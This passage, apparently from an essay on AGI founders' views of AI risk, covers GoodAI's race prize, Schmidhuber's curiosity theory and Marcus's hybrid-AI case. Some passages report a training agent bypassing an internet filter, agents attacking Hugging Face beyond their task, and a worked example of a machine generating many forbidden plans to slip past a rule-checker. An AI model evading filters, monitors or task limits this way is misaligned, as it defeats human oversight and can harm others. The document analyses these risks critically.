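Acceptance is worth considering, since a plan that everyone rejects will achieve nothing. But judging proposals by acceptance favours mild ones, because developers are less likely to accept a rule that removes their reward for cutting corners.

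Three entries won $3,000 each. Kesavan Athimoolam wrote about mitigating the race's problems. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified global solutions to the AI safety problem. Ehrik Aldana offered a theory of international coordination that considered how countries perceive the benefits and harms of AI. The three runners-up received $2,000 each. David Klimek presented a framework for managing AGI risks, Gordon Worley argued for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. Self-regulation and a guild would both have to deal with developers who refused to join or who broke the rules when a rival was close.

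The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Rosa (2018) said in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that he had wanted as many different ideas as possible at that stage. He said the next round would probably use more concrete measures and test how robust the solutions were.

GoodAI's work on the race was small, but it went well beyond signing a letter. The prizes came to 0.3 per cent of the Challenge's fund, but this was more than twice what GoodAI had paid out in its technical contest. That sum doesn't include the workshops or the staff time spent on the subject.

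### "As fast as possible" and the case for restraint

Rosa (2017), in *AI Race Avoidance*, wrote that safety had to be at the top of the agenda, yet his company's mission was to build AGI as fast as possible. He does not appear to have explained directly how he reconciled the two, but some of his statements suggest an answer. In his essay for the Singularity Weblog, he said that each day without AGI was another day humanity struggled with many hard problems. In a 2018 interview with Tara Chklovski, he said of working on AGI, "Maybe it's more risky", but thought it was still the best thing to work on because it could make everything else possible. He also told her that a race might leave one winner and everyone else losers, or that people might kill each other before anyone built AGI.

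Rosa could say that he opposed carelessness, not speed. The race model gives this some support, because a team that is fast through skill can take more precautions than a weaker rival without falling behind. But safety and speed sometimes conflict, and a mission to work "as fast as possible" doesn't give safety priority. Rosa had also added a team to the race by starting GoodAI. He and his colleagues acknowledged in their Tokyo report that a race could develop whatever the competitors' motives. Their first example was people who wanted to develop AI "as fast as possible to help humanity", which is almost exactly GoodAI's mission.

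A sceptic could add that a company in a race benefits from persuading others to slow down. GoodAI had about 20 researchers and engineers and was competing with much richer laboratories, so it would have had more time to catch up if they had slowed down.

The race model shows why a self-interested call for restraint can still be sincere. In the example with five teams that know nothing about capabilities, each has a 20 per cent chance of winning and the winner's AI has a 40 per cent chance of working. Each team's chance of success is therefore:

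0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent

If all five took full precautions, it would be 20 per cent, so every team would benefit from an agreement. But now suppose that four teams keep to the agreement and the fifth secretly lowers its safety to 0.7. Its chance of winning rises to 35 per cent, and its chance of success becomes:

0.35 × 0.7 = 24.5 per cent

The cheat does better than it would by keeping its word, as long as the others don't respond. If they all go back to cutting corners, its chance falls back to 8 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race too.

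A company's willingness to accept limits that outsiders can check is more informative than its motives. GoodAI published its research roadmap and encouraged others to do the same, but it does not appear to have said what would make it slow down.

### After the prize

GoodAI remained interested in the race through 2018. At a workshop in Berlin that June, participants discussed incentives to cooperate, the future of jobs and "Changing the doomsday discourse", according to GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018). In August, five of the prizewinners took part in a session on the race at a Prague conference that GoodAI helped to organise. Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, also worked with Stuart Armstrong, the lead author of the race model, on a white paper about coordination between great powers. The paper grew out of a 2018 meeting and was published in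 2020 (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, *Artificial General Intelligence*).

GoodAI does not appear to have held the follow-up round that Rosa expected. GoodAI's *Animal olympics results* describes another contest on the Challenge's website, but that contest tested agents on abilities such as spatial reasoning and did not concern competition between developers.

GoodAI now develops agents with long-term memory. In the biography on his blog, Rosa says he is focused on *Space Engineers 2* and on autonomous agents that control game characters or "swarms of autonomous and intelligent drones". Several years earlier, he told Red Herring that cheap, intelligent drones could change warfare and terrorism if automated weapons became easy for anyone to use. His current work does not show that he has stopped worrying about weapons, because drones have many peaceful uses and he does not say there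 what his are for.

### The race in 2026

In 2017 Rosa and colleagues assumed that a widely recognised, winner-takes-all race to self-improving AGI might begin in about 15 years. Nine years later, the heads of leading laboratories began publicly discussing how to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

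Some laboratories had already paused part of their work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until the end of that month, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed this to an agent that had got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

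GoodAI's view that competition would put pressure on safety has held up well. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely resembles the race model, in which a leader whose rivals know its capability takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks.

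GoodAI's proposed remedy looks less successful. Afanasjeva and colleagues hoped that cooperation would prevent a dangerous race before AGI arrived, but OpenAI paused in late September after misconduct by its own agents, without any agreement with its rivals requiring it to. The pause is good evidence that a laboratory will give up some speed when it can see a problem, though a longer pause while a competitor was catching up would be a much harder test.

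Later work also gives more support to GoodAI's call for openness than the original race model did. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race perpetually if the risk is low and do not race if it is high, but they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to encourage secrecy and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

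Amodei's evaluators could make hidden capabilities easier to detect, but only in laboratories that give them access. In 2017, Rosa and colleagues asked how anyone could guarantee a safe future if unknown developers refused to cooperate, and neither their prize competition nor the 2026 pledges produced an answer.

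## Jürgen Schmidhuber of NNAISENSE and Gary Marcus of Geometric Intelligence

Jürgen Schmidhuber is calm about the AI race that worried Marek Rosa, though he thinks nobody can stop it and expects machines to become vastly more intelligent than people. Gary Marcus doubts that today's methods will lead to such machines, but he signed a call for a pause and wants governments to regulate AI. Their concern about AI therefore depends on more than how powerful they expect it to become.

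Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist. With his student Sepp Hochreiter, he developed long short-term memory, a type of neural network that Google later used for speech recognition. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he told a Spanish audience that as a teenager he decided to build an artificial scientist much smarter than himself, which would solve the mysteries of the universe so that he could retire. He began publishing on self-improving machines in 1987 and co-founded NNAISENSE in 2014.

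### Rewarding a machine for learning

An artificial scientist needs a reason to investigate the world when nobody has given it a task. Schmidhuber's solution is artificial curiosity, which he has worked on since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a machine that records everything it senses and does, and keeps looking for patterns that let it store the record in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity is one such pattern, because a short formula can replace much of the detail in many observations of falling apples. The machine earns a reward for each improvement:

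curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a robot's recording of a swinging pendulum takes up 1,000 bits. Once the robot learns that the motion repeats, it needs only 300 bits and earns a reward of 700. If it later gets the recording down to 280 bits, it earns another 20, and after that it can earn no more from the pendulum. Random static on a screen also takes up 1,000 bits, but the robot earns nothing from it because there is no pattern to find. The robot earns almost nothing from a dark room, because it can predict the room perfectly almost at once.

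Another part of the machine learns which actions bring the most reward. It avoids both the static and the dark room, and looks for things it cannot yet predict but could learn to. Schmidhuber meant curiosity to work alongside other goals, on the assumption that a machine that understands the world better should also be better at the tasks people give it. He noted that this assumption ignores the possibility that curiosity is harmful and "kills the cat".

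### From curiosity to an interest in life

Schmidhuber now expects curiosity to make advanced AI friendly to living things. In a podcast episode released in January 2025, he argued that superintelligent AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and will want to protect life, according to the description in Metacast's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025). This fits his theory, since living things and human societies contain an enormous number of patterns, and a curious machine that destroyed them would lose a source of reward.

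Curiosity gives a machine a real reason not to wipe out life carelessly, but this protection may not last. In Schmidhuber's theory, a machine gets bored once it has learned the patterns, or when it could learn more easily about something else. A more intelligent machine would presumably get bored with people sooner. He also told his Spanish audience that only specialists, the "AI historians", would want to know all the details of how AI began.

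Being interesting to a curious machine can also put people in danger. Biologists find mice fascinating and kill millions of them, because experiments often reveal more than watching does. A curious machine might learn a great deal by releasing a new disease in a city, and the formula would not penalize the deaths. It might also be able to study its origins from records, without living people, as historians study ancient Rome. Its designers could add a penalty for harming people, but they would then have to define harm and make avoiding it one of the machine's goals, which is the problem Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was meant to solve.

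### Ants and car parks

In a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG, Schmidhuber gave a different reason not to be afraid. He said that most beings are mainly interested in others like themselves, because they share goals and can cooperate or compete. Politicians are interested in other politicians, and frogs in other frogs. He therefore expected superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another, and about as interested in people as people are in ants. He pointed out that humans don't kill ants just because humans are smarter, and that there are still far more ants than people.

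This argument doesn't depend on curiosity, and it conflicts with Schmidhuber's claim that AIs will protect people because they find life interesting. Here he says that AIs will leave people alone because they don't find them very interesting. Both could be true if AIs had a mild interest in people, or if some AIs cared about people much more than others did. But neither interest nor indifference is enough to keep people safe.

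Schmidhuber is right that ants have survived as a group, but his comparison also implies that a great many of them die, since humans kill ants all the time, usually without noticing. Stino's *Wenn die Maschine sich selbst verbessert* describes an interview in which Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group Control AI, used ants to make the opposite point to Schmidhuber's. In Leahy's example, a construction company flattens an anthill because it needs a car park, not because it hates ants.

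When a journalist asked when AI would replace people, Schmidhuber answered that nobody wants to replace them and that humans never replaced the ants, according to SRF's *Die Menschheit ist bloss Steigbügelhalter für etwas Grösseres*. But ants have also survived human indifference because they are small, breed quickly and can live in places that people don't want. Tigers and rhinos have done much worse because they need land that people use, and their decline didn't require anyone to want to replace them. Humans need farmland, cities and power stations, so in this respect they are more like rhinos than ants.

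### Room in space

Schmidhuber has a better argument, which is that Earth has very few resources. In 2017 he predicted that AIs would spread across the Milky Way because most resources lie outside the thin layer of Earth where life exists (Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*). He told the Chinese technology site Jazzyear that this layer receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy (Tian's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, 2024). Robots don't need air or mild weather, so they could live where most of the Sun's energy is and would have little reason to fight over Earth.

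Before AIs could mine asteroids, they would still need factories, power stations and rockets made from materials on Earth. If machines working towards this used 1 per cent of the world's electricity, and their use doubled every year, they would need all of it in less than seven years. Some of them might have left Earth by then, but the most dangerous competition with people could come before most of them did.

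The resources in space don't guarantee that the machines would spare Earth afterwards either. By the logic of instrumental convergence, a machine that seeks as many resources as possible has a reason to take even a billionth more if it gains more than it uses up in taking them. Yudkowsky made this point about solar energy in a 2024 essay, *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*, arguing that machines that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would leave Earth in the dark unless they deliberately left a gap.

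They would lose very little by leaving that gap, which is a point in Schmidhuber's favour. A machine that cared about people even slightly might leave it. But it would have to care at least that much, and the size of the solar system would not make it care.

Schmidhuber thinks a single all-powerful superintelligence is unrealistic and expects many AIs with different goals to compete and collaborate, according to the podcast index VoiceRank. Some of them might defend people against others. But competition could make it harder for an AI to sacrifice even a few resources for people, because it would be at a disadvantage against AIs that didn't.

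He also told Jazzyear that there will be enormous commercial pressure to build societies of machines that can mine materials, repair themselves and copy themselves. These are the self-replicating machines that Hawkins fears most. Schmidhuber looks forward to them, and expects companies to build them because their owners will become very rich.

### "The survivors will define this in hindsight"

Schmidhuber had described this competition much more bluntly in 2011, three years before he co-founded NNAISENSE, in LessWrong's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. When asked how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, he replied, "Low for the next few months." When asked about the probability that an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he called it high for the next few decades, mostly because he thought some of his own work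 was almost there. Hawkins, George and Phoenix all doubted such a hard takeoff.

The work he had in mind included the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change would help it achieve its goal. Users could give the machine any goal they could express precisely, and the proof would not show whether that goal was a good one.

For this reason, Schmidhuber thought that attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". Once somebody published a practical recipe for AI, many people would use it with different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. The laws of physics and the supply of resources would determine which AIs multiplied and became dominant. The survivors would define in hindsight which values are good, he argued, since only survivors promote their values.

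One LessWrong commenter agreed about the recipe but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that nobody should publish it. Another saw a contradiction between a takeoff lasting hours and a future with many rival AIs, because the first AI could take over before any rivals appeared. Someone replied that the world is a big place, and that an AI with no physical means of acting could run into many practical problems. Such delays would give rivals some time to appear without making any of them friendlier.

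Schmidhuber's forecast is about as bleak as anything SIAI published. He gives no reason to think that AIs that became dominant by gathering resources fastest would have any use for people. He may be right about what the survivors will say about themselves, but that gives people today no reason to accept the outcome.

Schmidhuber's 2011 answers are hard to reconcile with the ant comparison, in which AIs have nothing to gain from harming people. In 2011 he expected AIs with conflicting goals to compete for resources. He could reply that they will do most of their competing in space, but this again does not cover the period before they get there.

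Schmidhuber's values explain more of his calm than either argument does. He told SRF that the era of human dominance will probably end, and that this isn't bad. He sees beauty in humanity's role in helping the universe become more complex. When someone at the 2024 talk asked about losing control of AI, he said he didn't have "exactly a reassuring message" but saw little reason to worry. Shane Legg, who did his doctorate at the same Swiss institute, became far more worried than Schmidhuber.

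Schmidhuber doesn't want people to die out. He expects them to keep inventing "luxury jobs", which involve dealing with other people in new ways, while smarter beings pursue their own goals. But because he is content for machines to inherit the universe, he can stay calm about outcomes that most people would consider catastrophic.

### Hydrogen bombs and commercial pressure

In 2023, when many AI researchers began warning of extinction, Schmidhuber said in FAZ's *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos* that hydrogen bombs could wipe out civilisation within two hours without any help from AI, and that existing AI was more than harmless in comparison. He thought some of the researchers issuing warnings probably just wanted attention. A year later he told Jazzyear that AI "currently" posed no new existential threats.

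This was a reasonable judgement of the AI systems of 2023, but it doesn't apply to the machines Schmidhuber expects. In November 2024 he said an AI better than people at basically everything could still take "months, if not years". If it might arrive that soon, the harmlessness of earlier systems is little reason not to worry. A world with both dangerous AI and hydrogen bombs would also be more dangerous than a world with only the bombs.

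Schmidhuber opposed a pause partly because he thought it would fail. He told the Guardian in 2023 that countries with different goals would never all join a moratorium, Fox News reported. He added that people can use the same AI tools against those who misuse them. In 2024 he made a similar point about weapons, saying that nobody could prevent an AI arms race because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions. His argument that a pause is impossible would be just as strong if AI were extremely dangerous.

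Schmidhuber also relies on commercial pressure. He estimates that about 95 per cent of AI research aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier, because companies have to sell products that people want. This gives companies a reason to make their products useful and safe for customers, but customers have no such influence over a machine that isn't for sale. In the same talk, Schmidhuber said that AIs will eventually stop being tools, and that AIs free to set their own goals will become smarter than those that aren't.

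When Jazzyear asked about people who think there is no room for trial and error with AGI, Schmidhuber compared them to someone who refuses to have children because a baby might become a serial killer. He recommended educating both babies and AIs to be friendly, rational and responsible. Education may well help, but Schmidhuber thought in 2011 that an AI could copy itself or improve its own intelligence within days, which a murderer can't do. In June 2023, according to VoiceRank's account of another podcast, he also saw limits to how far anyone could guarantee that advanced systems would have human values.

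Schmidhuber's role at NNAISENSE is unlikely to have caused these views. Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* reported that he saw no reason to fear smarter machines and identified him as the company's co-founder and chief scientist. That position gave him a financial reason to reassure people, but he had made much the same forecast in 2011 and had been less reassuring about it.

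### Marcus and the danger of mediocre AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University, also wrote about the danger from AI before he started his company. In *Moral Machines* (2012), an essay for The New Yorker, he asked whether a driverless car should risk its owner's life to avoid a bus full of children. He also explained that Asimov's laws of robotics would be hard to put into practice because a robot told not to harm people would first have to understand what harm is.

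A year later, in *Why We Should Think About the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2013), Marcus discussed Omohundro's argument and concluded that once computers can reprogram and improve themselves, nobody can simply dismiss the risk that they will outwit people in a struggle for resources. Marcus is now best known for doubting AI's abilities, but he took the five-step argument seriously before he co-founded Geometric Intelligence in 2014.

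Uber bought Geometric Intelligence in December 2016, and Marcus left Uber a few months later. His best-known calls for regulation came more than six years after the sale. They are good evidence of what he believes now, but they don't show whether he would have accepted such rules when he was running an AI company.

In March 2023 Marcus signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause. The same week, in *AI Risk ≠ AGI Risk* (2023), he explained that his immediate worry was what he called mediocre AI, which is unreliable but used everywhere, rather than superintelligent machines escaping human control. Criminals and terrorists could use mediocre AI too, and he thought that propaganda and terrorism might lead to a nuclear war or a deliberate pandemic. Such a disaster might kill a great many people without killing everyone.

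Marcus has put the chance of human extinction at no more than a few per cent, but he considers a lesser catastrophe much more likely. Someone can therefore think extinction unlikely and still strongly support regulation. He and Schmidhuber disagreed sharply about the same chatbots in 2023 because Schmidhuber was considering whether they could destroy civilisation by themselves, while Marcus was considering what people would do with them.

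Marcus testified to the US Senate in May 2023, alongside Sam Altman, and compared the new systems to bulls in a china shop. He proposed safety reviews before companies release AI widely, similar to those for new medicines, and an agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them. These measures would cover accidents and misuse at companies that obey the law, but they would do less about a criminal with a copy of an openly published model, because no agency could recall it.

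### Rules that hold in every case

Marcus wants hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with symbols, the explicit rules and variables of logic and ordinary computer programs. His reasons go back to *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which discusses training a neural network to return whatever binary number it receives. The training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. People who see these examples work out that the output equals the input, and they apply that rule to any number. When the simple networks that Marcus studied received an odd number, such as 1111, they tended to return 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training.

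The network had learned a pattern in its examples, whereas the rule contains a variable that can stand for any number. Many safety constraints also contain variables. "Never transfer money without the owner's approval" applies to every owner, amount and excuse, including ones nobody thought of during training. A network trained only on examples of refused transfers may fail when a request looks different from all of them. A hybrid system could state the constraint explicitly and check every proposed transfer against it.

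Today's language models are far more capable than those early networks, so the odd-number example alone is weak evidence about them. Marcus updated the argument in *Generative AI's Crippling and Widespread Failure to Induce Robust Models of the World* (2025), where he pointed out that language models can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. If a system can't follow rules it can state perfectly, he sees no reason to trust it to follow vaguer ones about harm.

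This is why Marcus's doubts about language models increase his concern. If he is right, a company can't fix the problem by instructing a model to behave, and more training of the same kind will leave unusual cases in which it fails. Failures that are rare in testing become common once hundreds of millions of people use the system. However, a program can enforce a rule only if it can identify what the rule covers. It can easily record whether the owner approved a transfer, but not whether advice is harmful, as Marcus had seen when he wrote about Asimov's laws.

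### A better reasoner with the wrong goal

Hybrid AI could also make a misaligned machine more dangerous. Reasoning reliably about rules would help a machine obey its constraints, but it would help just as much with planning, writing software and finding gaps in those constraints. Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that language models had improved partly because developers gave them symbolic tools, such as the ability to run code. If so, part of his programme has already made AI more capable without guaranteeing the obedience he wanted.

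An invented example shows how much depends on what the machine is trying to do. Suppose a rule-checker catches 99 out of every 100 forbidden plans. A careless machine that proposes one forbidden plan in every 1,000 tasks would get one past the checker about once in 100,000 tasks. Now suppose that a machine wants to get round the rules and thinks of 500 different forbidden plans for a single task:

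1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

The machine would almost certainly find a plan that the checker missed. These figures assume that the checker's mistakes are independent and that nobody reacts when it catches a plan. If people shut the machine down after its first attempt, its chance of success would be only 1 per cent. A checker is much more useful when it also alerts someone who can intervene.

An AI can also represent a constraint without obeying it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they knowingly went beyond their task. Marcus could reply that the limit should have been a rule in a separate program with the power to block their actions. Such a program might have stopped them without changing their goals, as long as agents that good at hacking couldn't get around it.

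## Did beliefs about how to build AGI shape beliefs about its dangers?

The founders had very different plans for building AGI and feared different things. Most of them also defended their views of the danger with ideas from their own research, so the research may have produced those views.

| Founder | Route to AGI | Expected speed | Where goals come from | Main danger named | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
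| Hawkins | Copy the neocortex | Up to 20 years to finish the job (2020) | Builders add them to a learner that has none | Self-replication and human misuse | Argued against the risk in books and interviews |
| Goertzel | Many cognitive processes in one design | Around 2029, then faster (2025) | Explicit top goals, shaped by teaching | Malicious users and control by an elite | Open-source code and a decentralised network |
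| George and Phoenix | Software based on principles of the brain | Gradual, over many years (2015–16) | Users set tasks, and common sense limits them | None in particular | Signed open letters and put social good above profit |
| Rosa | A curriculum of skills | 3 to 30 years (2017) | Users set them after teachers have taught skills | A careless race | Workshops and a prize |
| Schmidhuber | Neural networks driven by curiosity | Rapid self-improvement within decades (2011) | Users, curiosity and later the AIs themselves | Hydrogen bombs, more than existing AI | Opposed a pause |
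| Marcus | Neural networks combined with symbols | Slow with today's methods | People, partly through explicit rules | Unreliable AI in wide use | Signed a call for a pause and proposed regulation |

At least four other explanations are possible, and each predicts something different. If a founder's approach to AGI determines his view of the risk, founders who share an approach should agree about the danger. If the expected date of AGI matters most, the founders who expect it soonest should be the most worried. If contact with the AI risk community matters most, the founders who know its arguments best should be the most convinced.

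Commercial interest is likely to make founders play down the danger while they have a company to protect, so they probably speak more freely before and after. Temperament could explain both their technical beliefs and their views on the danger, because a confident person may be more likely to believe that a neglected approach will work and that the result will be harmless. Such a person would probably be relaxed about other dangers too.

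Seven founders are far too few to separate five explanations statistically. It is more useful to compare people who are alike in one respect and differ in another, though this can only rule out the simplest version of each explanation.

### People who learned from Hawkins

George took the neocortical approach from Numenta to Vicarious, and neither he nor Hawkins expects AI to turn on humanity. Their agreement fits the idea that a shared approach leads to a shared view of risk, but their reasons differ. Hawkins's is that the machine would have no motives, and George's is that it would have common sense. If the neocortical approach had led both men to their conclusion, their reasons should be more similar. The approach may still have made both men confident that a machine modelled on the brain would be understandable.

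Byrnes is a better test, because he shares much of Hawkins's picture of the brain and still fears human extinction. That picture alone therefore cannot explain either man's conclusion. They disagree about how hard it would be to give an AGI the right goals, which a theory of the neocortex does not cover. Byrnes also has a professional interest in AI being dangerous, since he works in AI safety and would have less to do if Hawkins were right. But he took up the subject as a hobby before it became his job.

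One reader of Byrnes's review had studied neuroscience for several years, largely because of Hawkins's first book. This reader came to believe that existing data was nearly enough to work out the brain's learning algorithm. That made the work seem more dangerous, and the reader stopped trying, worried that finding the algorithm without enough safety preparation could be bad for humanity.

The other is Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team. Hawkins helped convince him that a simple learning algorithm could reach AGI if scaled up. Ng then built the kind of deep networks that Hawkins rejects, and in 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was therefore as calm about the danger as Hawkins, despite their disagreement about the technology. Byrnes agreed with Hawkins about much of the technology but disagreed with him about the danger.

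### Shane Legg, Goertzel and Schmidhuber

Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist, had close links with two of the founders. He worked for Goertzel at Webmind, the AI company Goertzel ran before Novamente, and later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. He then took his doctorate at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's institute in Switzerland. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had done some of his own work on one of Schmidhuber's research grants. Legg completed his thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010.

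In 2011 a blogger who wanted to find out how academics saw the danger of AI asked Legg and Schmidhuber similar questions (*Interview series on risks from AI*). Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When asked how AI compared with other existential risks, Schmidhuber said only that he guessed AI risks were "less predictable" (*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*).

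Legg thought humanity would probably die out eventually, but he distinguished between extinction within a million years and extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He put the chance of the latter at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged human suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so efficiently.

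Legg was more worried than Schmidhuber, even though Schmidhuber was more confident that a hard takeoff would happen, so expecting one cannot explain the difference. Legg thought a machine's self-improvement could be very fast, or impossible because extra computing power might bring sharply diminishing returns. He expected the people who understood the first human-level AGI to scale it up themselves before the machine took over its own improvement.

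Legg was also close to Goertzel on how to make AGI safe. He described a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers could hardly make a human-level machine safe in advance when they did not agree on what intelligence was or how such a machine would work. He thought theory could help with some questions, but that abstract analysis would be shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI. Goertzel gave a similar reason for building early systems first. Both thought safety would require practical knowledge, but they disagreed about how worried to be while acquiring it.

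Legg's definition of intelligence may explain part of his concern. He and Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this definition, a more intelligent machine is better at achieving its goals, so the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, seems almost obvious. Hawkins defines intelligence as learning a model of the world, which doesn't involve goals. Each founder's definition affected which parts of the risk argument he found natural.

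But these ideas did not determine how worried he was. Legg was alarmed and Schmidhuber was calm, though their theories were closely related and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also leaves the choice of goal to its user. Hutter, whose theory of ideal intelligence was the basis of Legg's research, later co-wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which lists the safety problems that researchers had identified and recent work on solving them.

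Values explain the difference between Legg and Schmidhuber better than technical beliefs do. Schmidhuber is content for machines to take over, so he can accept the early premises of the risk argument without being alarmed by its conclusion. Goertzel, who hopes to become more than human himself, is a less extreme case than Schmidhuber. Someone who does not want machines to replace people as the main force in the world will see the forecast of a machine takeover as a warning.

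### Expected dates

Founders with similar forecasts of when AGI will arrive also differed in how worried they were about it. In 2011 Legg gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. Goertzel now forecasts AGI around 2029, only a year after Legg's 50 per cent date, but he wants to go ahead with building it. Marcus and George both expected slow progress, but Marcus wants regulation and George saw little to fear.

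A change in one person's forecast is a cleaner test, because his temperament and general approach stay much the same. Hawkins had expected researchers to finish reverse-engineering the neocortex by 2019, but in 2020 he guessed that it could take up to 20 more years. His view of the danger did not change, which makes sense because that view does not depend on when the work is finished.

When people expect AGI to arrive still affects how urgent they consider its dangers. Someone who expects it in a century can think it extremely dangerous and leave the problem for later, while someone who expects it in five years may have to choose between building it and trying to stop it. A founder's approach to building AGI can indirectly influence his view of the danger if it affects when he expects AGI to arrive.

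There is some evidence that beliefs about how to build AGI shaped beliefs about its dangers. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Goertzel's father Ted surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference on AGI, and most of them expected human-level AI within decades. A LessWrong commenter later recalled that forecasts from a survey at an AGI conference, probably this one, clustered in the next few decades, which were also the rest of the respondents' careers, and then fell off rapidly. The commenter suspected that many researchers thought their own approach had a good chance of success and that nobody else would succeed for a very long time if they failed.

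Another commenter doubted that this bias was strong and said that people who looked further into AGI research tended to expect AGI sooner, even if they hoped it was far away. Both explanations could be true, since people who know a field well may notice progress that outsiders miss, and people who expect quick success are more likely to enter the field and stay in it.

The survey also suggests that a shared approach to building AGI does not reliably lead to a shared view of its risks. Most respondents favoured an integrative approach, like Goertzel's, over one that relied on a single technique, but they disagreed widely about whether AGI would turn out badly for humanity. Agreement should have been easiest to find at a conference with so many supporters of one approach. However, the twenty-one respondents were a small and unusual group, and one of the researchers who questioned them was a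 leading advocate of the integrative approach.

### How much familiarity with the argument matters

Goertzel knew SIAI's argument as an insider but rejected its strongest claim, the Scary Idea. In his 2010 essay, which IEET republished, he wrote that most other knowledgeable futurists who knew SIAI's perspective closely also rejected the Scary Idea, and he named Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil.

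That list is Goertzel's summary of other people's views, and it includes Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote the best-known book on AI risk. Bostrom could reject the claim that disaster was highly likely and still think the danger deserved years of work. Contact with SIAI may have persuaded people that the risk was serious, but not that disaster was highly likely.

The founders also differed in how deeply they engaged with the argument. Hawkins discussed Stuart Russell's book with his colleagues but misunderstood part of its central claim, so his disagreement is weak evidence of how someone who understood the argument well would respond. Rosa appointed Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic researchers in the field, as a judge of GoodAI's prize on the AI race. This contact may have encouraged Rosa's safety work, or Rosa may have sought it out because he was already concerned,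 but in either case he kept trying to build AGI.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the same pattern among AI experts in general. P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Earlier surveys had mostly asked researchers when AI would reach certain abilities, while Field wanted to know why they disagreed so much about its dangers. He asked 111 experts how familiar they were with AI safety ideas, what objections they had and how they reacted to particular arguments.

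In Field's survey, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. Those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This suggests that learning the arguments increases concern, but does not prove it, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

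Reading about AI safety could appear to change minds even if it changed none. Suppose that 50 out of 100 experts are worried about AI, and that 60 per cent of the worried experts and 20 per cent of the others choose to read about AI safety. Nobody changes their mind as a result.

readers who are worried: 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 75 per cent

non-readers who are worried: 20 ÷ (20 + 40) = 33 per cent

The gap is large even though reading the arguments had no effect. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to ask people about their views, give the arguments to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone again later.

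Differences in familiarity cannot explain disagreements among people who all know the subject well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites estimates of about 0 per cent from Yann LeCun, about 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100 per cent from Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. All five have argued about AI risk in public.

Field found that the experts tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they may be unable to control. Several people in the founders' debate fit this division well. Hawkins and George think of AI mainly as a tool and see no existential danger in it, while Byrnes expects a capable brain-like machine to act as an agent and is very worried.

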